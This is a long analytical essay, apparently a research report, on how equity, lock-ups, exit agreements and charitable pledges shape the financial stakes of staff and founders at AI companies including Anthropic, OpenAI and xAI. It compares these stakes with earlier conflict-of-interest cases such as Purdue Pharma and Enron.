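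The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Elon Musk controlled both companies, so independent buyers and sellers did not set these values. The deal priced SpaceX's shares at just under $527 each before the split. Two months earlier, SpaceX had aimed for $421 in a share sale, according to The Decoder.

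In June, however, SpaceX sold shares to the public at a higher price of $135 each, equivalent to $675 before the split (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.77 trillion. The next table follows an xAI employee who had 10,000 vested RSUs at the merger and converted them into 7,165 SpaceX shares.

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of the holding |
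|---|---|---|
| February 2, merger | $105.32, adjusted for the split | $755,000 |
| June 11, IPO price | $135.00 | $967,000 |
| June 15, second day's close | $192.50 | $1.38 million |
| Peak, before August | Over $225 | Over $1.61 million |
| November 27 | $127.44 | $913,000 |
| December 4, close | About $132 | $946,000 |

The June 15 price comes from PitchBook (2026), and the November price comes from EconoTimes' *SPCX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). Figures in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply the December 4 price.

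Staff under the standard lock-up could not sell at the peak. *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO* (Brown, 2026) reports that the shares rose above $225 and then fell below the IPO price by early August. *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today* (Towfighi, 2026) reports that the first release from the lock-up, of more than 900 million shares, came on August 6. The day before, the price had fallen nearly 13% to roughly $108, judging by the drop in market value. At that price the 10,000 RSUs were worth about $774,000, barely more than the cash offer.

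Under the timetable in the filing, the last shares in the standard six-month lock-up can be sold from December 8, so xAI's staff will be able to sell their vested stock much sooner after the IPO than Anthropic's staff will.

SpaceX reserved 5% of the IPO, worth $3.75 billion, for people its executives chose, including a few employees. The lock-up didn't apply to these shares, so buyers could sell them immediately. Someone who bought $100,000 of them could have sold them for about $143,000 at the close on the second day.

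### How much xAI's staff hold

SpaceX does not report xAI employees' equity separately, but its filing gives an upper limit on part of it. On March 31, 2026, staff across the whole company, including those who build rockets and satellites, held about 134 million options with an average exercise price of $27.65, and 129 million RSUs. At $132 a share, these awards are worth about $31 billion after exercise costs, a tenth of the equivalent figure for Anthropic. This excludes a class of options that belongs almost entirely to Musk, as well as shares that staff already own, which could be worth a lot at a company founded in 2002. Musk has about 4.8 billion shares, worth about $630 billion, and another 1.3 billion that vest only if certain conditions are met, such as a city of a million people on Mars.

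Stock-based compensation in SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, was $1.06 billion in 2025. About $588 million of that was a one-off cost from changing the terms of old awards to X's staff, and $28 million was for an award to Musk. The remaining $447 million is less than a thirteenth of what OpenAI recorded for the same year. As at other fast-growing companies, the accounting cost leaves out later gains in the value of the shares.

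xAI's earliest employees had the most to gain and may have forfeited much of it. At the start of 2025, SpaceX's combined accounts included 109 million restricted shares that had been worth almost nothing when granted. They were probably xAI's, because xAI started in 2023, when SpaceX's own shares were already valuable. The companies cancelled 42 million of them during 2025, which usually happens when the owner leaves before vesting. Those shares would have been worth $5.7 billion at the IPO price.

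More people left after the merger. Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, according to an investor group's letter described in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Staff across SpaceX then forfeited another 10 million RSUs in the six weeks to May 11, about 8% of those outstanding, though the filing doesn't show how many of those staff worked on AI.

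### How far SpaceX stock depends on AI

At the merger, xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's value. On those figures, a 30% fall in the value of AI businesses would cost someone with $5 million of SpaceX stock about $300,000, the same as at Alphabet. AI brought in 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, $3.2 billion out of $18.7 billion, while losing $6.4 billion. AI's share of revenue is growing. PitchBook forecasts revenue of $37.5 billion for 2026, of which space and satellite internet would provide only about $19.5 billion. If AI made up half of SpaceX's value, the same fall would cost the shareholder $750,000.

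Much of the new revenue comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than four times what SpaceX's whole AI business earned in 2025. xAI's staff therefore have a financial interest in Anthropic's growth. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

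## What would an insider lose by leaving, speaking out or backing a slowdown?

An employee who leaves an AI company loses any equity that has not vested. Employees who criticise their company in public can lose their jobs, and until May 2024 former OpenAI staff who criticised the company could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. A slowdown could lower the value of all of an insider's equity. An Anthropic employee with the average stake, worth $44 million at the IPO price, would lose $13.2 million if its value fell 30%. But hardly any employee can cause or prevent a slowdown, so most would lose far less by supporting one.

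### Leaving before equity vests

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026 after four months there. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so Coxon left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The size of his award is not public. If it was $2 million vesting evenly over four years, he would have received $250,000 of stock by staying two more months, and the rest over the following three and a half years.

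Coxon still has a financial interest in AI because he kept equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. That equity would probably lose value if his warning helped slow the whole industry, but it might gain value if the warning hurt only Anthropic.

Newcomers who leave lose the largest fraction of their equity. An early hire whose first award vested long ago can resign and keep nearly all of theirs. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had been with their employers for years and presumably had vested stock.

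The loss also depends on where the person goes next. A competitor can replace forfeited stock with a new award, but a university or charity usually can't. Unvested equity therefore discourages people from leaving the AI industry more than from changing companies within it, and is hardest on someone who thinks every frontier company is too dangerous to work for.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

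Many technology companies restrict what former employees may disclose, but they rarely threaten vested equity to do it. In return for accepting such restrictions, OpenAI offered people only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

Leaked documents that Vox published five days after Piper's story show how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign a release. A letter gave them 60 days to sign or lose their vested units, and most signed. In at least two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

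One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI's staff had few other ways to sell their stock, so he would have kept his but might not have been able to sell it for years. OpenAI could have barred him and still said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

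The founding documents of the company that held staff equity also let OpenAI reduce vested equity to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", for anyone it dismissed, and choose who could join each share sale.

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's story. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". But he had signed those founding documents on April 10, 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, but his own signature was on a letter that set out the 60-day rule. Altman's account could be true, since executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, but it would mean that nobody at the top had checked terms that controlled most of their employees' wealth.

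On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual provision is one in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

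An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell their shares at the same price wherever they worked. The spokesperson said OpenAI did not expect this to change, but the company did not promise to let its critics join future share sales.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, putting at risk equity that TIME valued at about $2 million. He estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth, which would leave them no more than about $350,000 in other wealth.

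He probably didn't lose the equity in the end. Piper wrote at the time that he had had to give it up, but 80,000 Hours, in its introduction to a later interview with him, says only that he risked it. OpenAI's message of May 23 also covered people who had refused to sign. If the $2 million was based on OpenAI's valuation at the time, about $80 billion, and the units later became shares without any loss, they would be worth about $22 million at the November 2026 valuation.

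But Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he refused, so his decision is good evidence that some people will give up most of their wealth to be able to speak freely. We can infer little from it about how common such people are, since most of his former colleagues signed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, also turned down money. He says the company dismissed him shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million would have vested, then offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers. This was closer to an ordinary bargain than Kokotajlo's case, because Aschenbrenner had not yet earned the stock. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information, but Aschenbrenner says he would have received only a warning if he hadn't sent the board a memo about poor security.

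In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn". One demand was that companies not punish criticism about risk by interfering with vested equity. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, although the company had withdrawn its threats 12 days earlier.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected that staff at AI companies had always been free to discuss the dangers publicly as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to disclose what they heard. For someone who hopes to make AI safer from the inside, losing that access could matter more than losing stock.

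### What staff agree to now

The clearest recent dispute is at Google DeepMind, where many of the London staff had to agree not to disparage the company in order to be hired. The clause lasts for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

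Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want it to change the old contracts too. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause in Britain, where the law protects some whistleblowing. One employee said even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people".

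None of these reports mentions a threat to DeepMind employees' stock. Such a threat would be harder to carry out because employees can sell vested Alphabet shares on the stock market. OpenAI still controls when its staff can sell their shares, which gives it some power over them even without a ban on criticism. Its August 2026 sale was open to former staff, but the next one may have different terms.

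Less is public about the current exit terms at Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Whatever the terms, an outspoken employee can still lose their job. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) discusses this risk following OpenAI's latest dismissals. An employee who is fired usually loses the same unvested stock as one who resigns.

### What a slowdown would cost

Nobody knows how far AI companies' share prices would fall if governments or the companies themselves slowed development. As a rough illustration, suppose investors discount future profits by 12% a year, and a slowdown delays all of a company's profits without changing their size. A one-year delay would then lower the company's value by about 11%, and a three-year delay by about 29%.

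The next table shows what falls of 10% and 30% would cost two Anthropic employees. The recent hire has one year's grant of $870,000, the earlier upper estimate of Anthropic's average yearly equity pay. The table also gives each loss in years of salary at $200,000 a year, roughly where salaries for many OpenAI jobs start. For someone who earns $400,000, the same loss would equal half as many years.

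| | Average employee | Recent hire |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | $44 million | $870,000 |
| Loss from a 10% fall | $4.4 million | $87,000 |
| The same loss in salary | 22 years | 5 months |
| Loss from a 30% fall | $13.2 million | $261,000 |
| The same loss in salary | 66 years | 16 months |

Few of Anthropic's employees have cashed out enough to make such losses unimportant. If the average employee sold the permitted 10% on the first day at the IPO price and paid half in tax, they have $2.2 million in cash. A 30% fall in the rest of their stock would cost them $11.9 million, more than five times as much. The recent hire has probably sold almost nothing, because little of their grant has vested.

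Some of OpenAI's longer-serving staff are in a much safer position. Someone who sold $30 million of stock in October 2025 and still holds $34 million worth would lose $10.2 million if the share price fell 30%, about a third of what they received from the sale before tax.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, is a real example of someone with a short career and little cash from it. He told Roytburg (2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*) that he had about $700,000 of OpenAI stock, a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and could not sell it until after an IPO and lock-up. A 30% fall would cost him $210,000, about a year's salary. He still said publicly that the frontier companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell when they could. He thought a 50% fall was plausible, though by November investors were paying about 45% more for OpenAI's shares than in March.

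If Ho is right, a slowdown could also do less damage than the table implies. He thinks cheap competitors force frontier companies to spend more and more on each new model for an advantage that soon disappears. If every company slowed down together, each could save some of that money. A company that slowed down alone would save money too, but might lose customers to its competitors. So an employee with a lot of stock has a financial reason to prefer rules that slow every company over a slowdown by their own company alone.

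Anthropic would probably still lose value in a general slowdown. Investors value it at about 31 times its yearly revenue because they expect fast growth, and the company would have to pay for most of the computing power it has already ordered.

### Why cash makes it easier to object

An extra $1 million changes the life of someone with $100,000 much more than the life of someone with $100 million, because each additional dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility and often model it by measuring well-being as the natural logarithm of wealth. The effect of a loss on well-being is then ln(wealth after ÷ wealth before), so it depends on the percentage of wealth lost.

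The table applies this formula to five people. All of them except Kokotajlo are hypothetical.

| Person | Wealth before | Loss | Change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hire with $400,000 in savings resigns before $2 million of stock vests | $2.4 million | $2 million | −1.79 |
| Early hire resigns with 5% of their stock unvested | $260 million | $13 million | −0.05 |
| Employee with only company stock, which falls 30% | $44 million | $13.2 million | −0.36 |
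| Employee with $14 million of stock, which falls 30%, and $30 million in cash | $44 million | $4.2 million | −0.10 |
| Kokotajlo, if he had lost his equity | $2.35 million | $2 million | −1.90 |

The early hire gives up more than six times as much money as the new hire by resigning, but the effect on the early hire's well-being is about one thirty-fifth as large. This is why someone who is already rich may feel freer to resign or risk dismissal.

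A slowdown is different because it lowers the value of every shareholder's stock by the same percentage. In this model, a 30% fall hurts an employee whose only wealth is $44 million of stock as much as one whose only wealth is $870,000 of stock. The person with $30 million in cash suffers less because most of their money is outside the company. Supporting a slowdown is therefore easier for people who have sold stock than for those who still hold it all, however much it is worth.

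The logarithm may overstate how much the very rich mind a percentage loss. Someone whose wealth drops from $44 million to $31 million can still afford almost anything they want, and may hardly notice. But people also care about status and how their wealth compares with their colleagues', and these still matter to people with $30 million.

The known cases fit the model only loosely. Coxon had OpenAI equity to fall back on and the Google researchers had presumably kept their vested stock, as the model would predict, but Kokotajlo accepted the largest loss in the table.

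### Does a stake reward optimistic beliefs?

An employee with $44 million of Anthropic stock would lose money by deciding that AI is unsafe only if that belief led them to resign, speak out or sell. Their private opinion doesn't move the share price, so if they conclude tonight that the chance of a disaster is 20% rather than 2%, their stock will be worth the same tomorrow morning.

Even selling costs the employee nothing if they doubt the company's value and turn out to be right. A shareholder gains by judging the company's prospects accurately and can lose money by being too optimistic. Concern about danger doesn't have to make an employee sell either, because they may think that AI could kill everyone and also that Anthropic will be worth $10 trillion if it doesn't.

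Publicly supporting a slowdown would also cost most insiders little, apart from the risk to their job. The expected loss on their stock is the value of their holding, times the percentage by which a slowdown would lower it, times how much their support raises the chance of a slowdown. If a slowdown would lower the stock's value by 30%, an employee with $44 million who raises the chance by one in 100,000 has an expected loss of $132. An Anthropic founder with $27 billion who could raise the chance by 10 percentage points would have an expected loss of $810 million.

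The founder therefore makes more money by choosing one way than the other, while the employee would make the same money whichever side they supported. Anyone trying to show that the employee's stock biases their beliefs has to explain how the money influences an opinion it doesn't directly reward.

One possible explanation is social pressure. Suppose a public warning by one employee lowers Anthropic's share price by 0.01%. That employee loses $4,400 on an average holding, but the company's 5,300 staff together lose about $23 million. Each colleague loses too little to do much about it, but showing disapproval takes little effort. If enough people respond coldly to doubts, staff may stop voicing them, and new recruits may hear mostly from optimists.

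It is also unpleasant to work every day on something one thinks is dangerous. An employee can end the discomfort by leaving or by coming to think the work is safer. Unvested stock raises the financial cost of leaving but not of changing one's mind, so the pressure on beliefs could be strong even though the market never pays anyone for being optimistic. Experiments on biased judgement could help show whether this happens in practice.

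Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests a third way to deal with the discomfort. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", which implies that owning stock has not changed that belief. He also told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help justify pushing ahead. An employee who believes that less careful people will build the technology anyway can keep the job and the stock while still thinking it is dangerous. If money distorts beliefs at Anthropic, it may do so more by making competitors look worse than by making AI look safe. This is one former employee's impression after four months, and Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead.

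Founders' beliefs can affect their wealth more directly than ordinary engineers' beliefs can, because founders have to persuade investors, recruits and governments that their plans are sound. It is easier to persuade people of something you believe, so founders can profit from being optimistic.

### Accidents and catastrophes

Stock also gives insiders a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose that delaying a model for extra testing would lower Anthropic's value by 1% but remove a 2% chance of an accident that would halve the share price. The expected loss from the accident is also 1%, so shareholders would break even. If the accident were any more likely, they would gain from the delay.

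This works only for harms that would lower the share price, such as a leak of customers' data or a failure that leads to lawsuits. The share price gives no incentive to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone. Investors who fear an ordinary accident can protect themselves by selling their shares for cash, which lowers the price, but selling wouldn't help if they feared human extinction, because the cash would be useless too. If the testing in the example removed a 2% chance of extinction instead, the delay would still lower the share price by 1%, and no rise would offset it.

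An employee with $44 million of stock could lose money from a delay, but would lose nothing if the same sum were in government bonds. Either way, they would have every reason to want to survive, and perhaps more to look forward to than most people.

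## Do pledges to give the money away shrink the stake?

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity. If they keep the promise, a typical founder will keep about $5.4 billion of their current $27 billion. They are known to have given away only a small part so far, and they can change their minds about the rest. The pledge limits what founders can spend on themselves, but those who care about the causes they fund may still want a high share price.

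### What the founders promised

Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He argued that people who grow rich from AI should help society cope with its economic effects, and called the tech industry's dismissal of philanthropy "cynical and nihilistic", according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. He offered the pledge as a response to inequality, and one meant to protect the founders' judgement might have looked quite different.

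In January the founders' pledge covered 80% of their wealth, but Anthropic's S-1 refers only to 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic", as quoted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). This makes little difference while almost all their wealth is in Anthropic shares, but it could matter if they sell shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere.

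*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes its founders' pledges in the S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have set no deadline and named no recipients. They may give to charities directly or to private foundations that they could control.

The pledged sum has grown about sevenfold since Amodei published the essay in January. Forbes then put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, so 80% came to $3 billion. At the IPO price, each founder held about $20 billion and would have given away $16 billion and kept $4 billion. At the December 4 price, the pledged part is worth about $21.7 billion per founder, or $152 billion for all seven. Each founder would keep about $5.4 billion, which is more than the whole fortune Forbes estimated in January.

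How much the pledge shrinks a founder's private stake depends on how likely the founder is to honor it. A founder who sees a one in four chance of backing out would keep 40% of the shares on average, worth about $11 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were already discussing which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students.

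### How much has already moved

The clearest evidence of an actual gift is the 4.6 million shares that Amodei has put into donor-advised funds. Donors to these charitable accounts usually get an immediate tax deduction and later recommend which charities should receive the money. They cannot take the gift back, but the funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year, so the money can stay there for a long time.

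Amodei's 4.6 million shares are worth about $526 million at the December 4 price. If he counts them towards the pledge, he has fulfilled about 2.3% of it. Lichtenberg mentions no such shares for the other six founders, but the S-1's ownership table lists only shares that a person owns or votes, so any they gave away outright would not appear there.

The lack of large gifts since the IPO is weak evidence of whether the founders will keep their word. Pollard reports that the lock-up also stops many employees from giving away most of their shares until spring. The founders' lock-up is longer, up to 365 days from November 18 according to Canelakes, though some of their shares may be released after about 180 days.

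The founders would lose little power by giving their shares away. Sataua reports that a founder needs to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the IPO to remain a member of the company through which the founders hold their controlling vote. A founder could therefore give away the other 98% and still help decide how to cast that vote. The pledge covers only wealth, though Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, quotes Amodei's view that people leading the AI boom should "give away both their wealth and their power".

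### Anthropic's matching of staff donations

Anthropic adds its own shares when employees donate theirs. Canelakes, citing plan documents filed with the S-1, reports that the company gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. About half the staff take part.

In 2022, Anthropic's job advertisements offered the 3:1 match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Its careers page later offered a 1:1 match on up to a quarter, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. The table applies these terms to two hypothetical employees who each pledge the maximum.

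| | Early hire | Recent hire |
|---|---|---|
| Equity grant | $100 million | $4 million |
| Employee's pledge | $50 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic's match | $150 million | $1 million |
| Total for charity | $200 million | $2 million |
| Left for the employee, before tax | $50 million | $3 million |

The early hire gives up $50 million and directs $200 million to charity. A better offer would be hard to find elsewhere, so someone who wanted to give money away in 2022 had a strong reason to join Anthropic and stay until the stock vested.

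Amodei said in January that employees had pledged billions of dollars of shares, according to Fortune (2026). Those shares are now worth several times as much. If staff gave a tenth of their options and RSUs to charity, the gift would be worth about $31 billion before any match, and the average employee's private stake would fall from $59 million to $53 million.

Other shareholders pay for the match, because each new share slightly reduces their percentage of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed this cost to prospective investors before the IPO.

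### Pledges and programmes elsewhere

OpenAI has been slower to let staff donate. The Verge reports that the company let current and former employees donate eligible shares to charity about 18 months later than it had promised, and gave them little time to decide. It had used the prospect of donating equity to attract recruits. OpenAI controls when its staff can donate or sell their stock, whereas employees of Alphabet and Meta can donate vested shares whenever they like.

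Sam Altman has signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. The pledge is not legally binding, and because he has no direct equity in OpenAI, it would mostly cover his other investments.

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, have already given up their private gain, while Anthropic's founders have only promised to. In 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit so they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can spend depends on Anthropic's share price.

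The companies are also creating large charitable funds. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI to produce the largest charitable organisations in the world. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds the 846.8 million shares the company set aside, is worth about $97 billion at the December 4 price. These shares never belonged to the founders or employees, so the fund doesn't count towards anyone's pledge.

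### Does pledged money still affect judgement?

The case for discounting pledged money is that founders can't spend it on themselves if they give it away. A founder who means to keep the pledge therefore has a private stake of $5.4 billion rather than $27 billion. If a safety delay lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, that founder would personally lose $54 million instead of $272 million.

Some Anthropic employees make a version of this argument about themselves. One wrote in an online discussion that their equity does not affect their decisions much, and that being able to direct the money to good causes is worth the conflict of interest. Another promised not to treat pay or pledged donations as a reason to avoid quitting or speaking out. Both may be right about themselves, but people are poor judges of their own bias. Ruling out pledged donations as a reason also implies that they could be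 a reason to stay quiet.

Even the founder's private stake shrinks less under the pledge than the dollar figures suggest. If people care about the percentage of their wealth they lose, as in the logarithmic model, giving away 80% of the shares changes almost nothing, because a 30% fall in the share price still takes 30% of the value of the shares the founder keeps. Selling shares would reduce that loss, but the pledge doesn't require it.

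Donors may also care about the money they have pledged. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where each dollar does the most good. People who think this way can translate a change in the share price into a number of lives saved. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value takes $217 million from a typical founder's pledged shares, enough to save about 43,000 people if a charity can save a life for $5,000. Few people would feel as strongly about losing money they had meant to spend on luxuries.

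The real number would be lower, because no charity could spend so much at that price. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". But a donor can feel that a higher share price means more good done, even without an exact figure.

For employees whose donations Anthropic matches, a pledge can make the stake larger. The early hire in the table began with $100 million that depended on the share price. After pledging half, they have $50 million of their own and $200 million for charity. If they value a charitable dollar as much as one of their own, their stake is now $250 million. The recent hire's stake rises only from $4 million to $5 million.

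The Public Benefit Fund adds to the stake of anyone who cares what the fund will do. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. A rise of that size and the additional 2% would together more than double the fund's value.

Charitable motives do have one advantage over selfish ones, since someone who counts lives should also count the lives that AI could end. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 in 190,000 chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 43,000 lives, the same number as in the example. So if a delay that cost 1% of Anthropic's value reduced the risk of extinction by more than that, a founder thinking only about lives should choose the delay.

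That comparison depends on the founder's estimate of the risk. The founder can look up the share price but has to guess how much safer a delay would make the world, and evidence is unlikely to settle whether the answer is one in 10,000 or one in a million. A donor who badly wants to fund malaria nets or AI safety research could lean towards the lower number without noticing. They could also lean towards the higher one, since many people at Anthropic joined because they were worried about AI. The pledge changes what the money is for, but I see no reason to expect it to prevent wishful thinking.

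Donors also gain standing and influence from giving. Pollard reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Whatever the donor's motive, such a gift could win goodwill from an administration whose decisions affect Anthropic. A founder who gave away $20 billion would be among the most important philanthropists in history, and that standing would also depend on the share price.

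### The charities that expect the money

Pledges also give people outside the company an interest in its success. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, according to Pollard. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and Tuna set up, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014 and is one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

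Some charities are already spending in anticipation of more donations. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has stockpiled mobile phones so it can reach more people if donations surge. Its president, Nick Allardice, described his mood as "cautious optimism".

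Their caution comes partly from the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised large grants to effective altruist causes, and charities that relied on them suffered when his fraud came to light. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Anthropic has a real product and revenue, so charities shouldn't have to return its employees' donations the way some FTX grantees did. Transformer also reports that buyers have struggled to find employees willing to sell their shares, because many staff think the company is worth more than its valuation. If donors wait for a higher price and the shares fall instead, their charities will receive less.

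The problem is more serious for AI safety organisations, because some of them judge the company whose stock may pay their salaries. Writers within effective altruism have warned that donors from Anthropic will tend to favour research that helps the company build AI more safely over campaigns to stop or slow it. This could happen without any donor demanding loyalty. If 1,000 employees each gave to groups whose approach they found sensible, groups that wanted Anthropic to shut down would probably get very little, and the others would grow.

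Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Avoiding such dependence is harder when thousands of donors all hold the same stock. A charity can protect its budget by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them, but it may still be hoping for more the next year.

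## How much did insiders stand to gain in earlier cases of conflicted judgement?

In earlier industries, the best-documented sums range from a few million dollars a year for a Wall Street stock analyst to about $11 billion for the family that owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. The strongest evidence of distortion concerns the analysts, who had far less at stake than the owners and chief executives. In private emails, they disparaged companies whose shares they were telling the public to buy.

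### Choosing the cases

The table lists cases where courts, regulators, legislators or scholars examined someone's judgement and where a public record shows how much money was involved. Amounts are in the dollars of the time, except those for Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which are in January 2009 dollars.

| People | What they judged | Money on record | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sackler family, owners of Purdue Pharma | How to market an addictive painkiller | About $11 billion withdrawn, including $4.6 billion for taxes | 2008–2016 |
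| Bear Stearns' top five executives | How much risk the bank could take | $1.46 billion from bonuses and stock | 2000–2008 |
| Lehman Brothers' top five executives | How much risk the bank could take | $1.01 billion from bonuses and stock | 2000–2008 |
| Enron's 200 best-paid employees | How healthy the company was | $1.4 billion in pay | 2000 |
| Jack Grubman, stock analyst | Which telecom shares to buy | More than $67.5 million in pay | 1999–2002 |
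| Henry Blodget, stock analyst | Which internet shares to buy | Reportedly about $17 million in pay | 2000–2001 |
| Enron's ordinary staff | Whether to trust the company with their savings | About $3.2 billion lost | 2001 |

Tobacco executives, tobacco-funded scientists and credit-rating analysts are missing from the table because there is no comparable record of what they personally stood to gain. Their cases still show other ways money can influence a person's judgement.

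Every case in the table ended badly, because courts and regulators rarely investigate an executive who holds $500 million of stock and judges the risks well. Suppose 10,000 people have large stakes in something they judge, and investigators document 100 scandals among them. Those 100 could be the only cases of distorted judgement, or there could be 3,000, most of them undiscovered. The table would look the same either way, so it can't show how often people with large stakes still judge well. It also can't show that the stakes caused the failures, because people with nothing to gain make terrible decisions too.

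Public anger affects which cases are documented. Stulz, an economist at Ohio State University, describes the hearings, lawsuits and new laws that followed when conflicts of interest in finance became front-page news. Analysts with the same conflicts would have attracted much less attention if their clients had made money. Including only cases with a record of personal gains biases the list further towards large sums, since prosecutors and journalists work harder to trace a fortune than a $5,000 consulting fee.

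### What the Sacklers took out of Purdue

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. The Sackler family owned the company and so profited from its sales, and some family members sat on its board. In 2007, a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Thousands of later lawsuits accused Purdue of misleading marketing, according to Cyprus Mail's *US Supreme Court blocks Purdue Pharma bankruptcy settlement* (2024).

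The Sackler family withdrew $11 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2016, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Removes Nonconsensual Releases From the Bankruptcy Plan Quiver*, a note by the law firm Katten. About $4.6 billion of this went to taxes (Mother Jones, *Why the Supreme Court Blew Up the Purdue Opioid Settlement*, 2024), which leaves $6.4 billion. The Associated Press' *The Supreme Court rejects a nationwide opioid settlement* reports that the family withdrew more than $10 billion in the decade before Purdue's 2019 bankruptcy and that, by the family's account, about half went to taxes. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the withdrawals amounted to as much as 75% of Purdue's assets.

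Even the $6.4 billion is a rough measure of what the family gained from the misleading marketing. It includes profits that Purdue would have made by selling the drug honestly to patients who needed it, and it leaves out everything the family received in the drug's first 12 years. Several people also shared the money, so no one person gained close to the whole amount.

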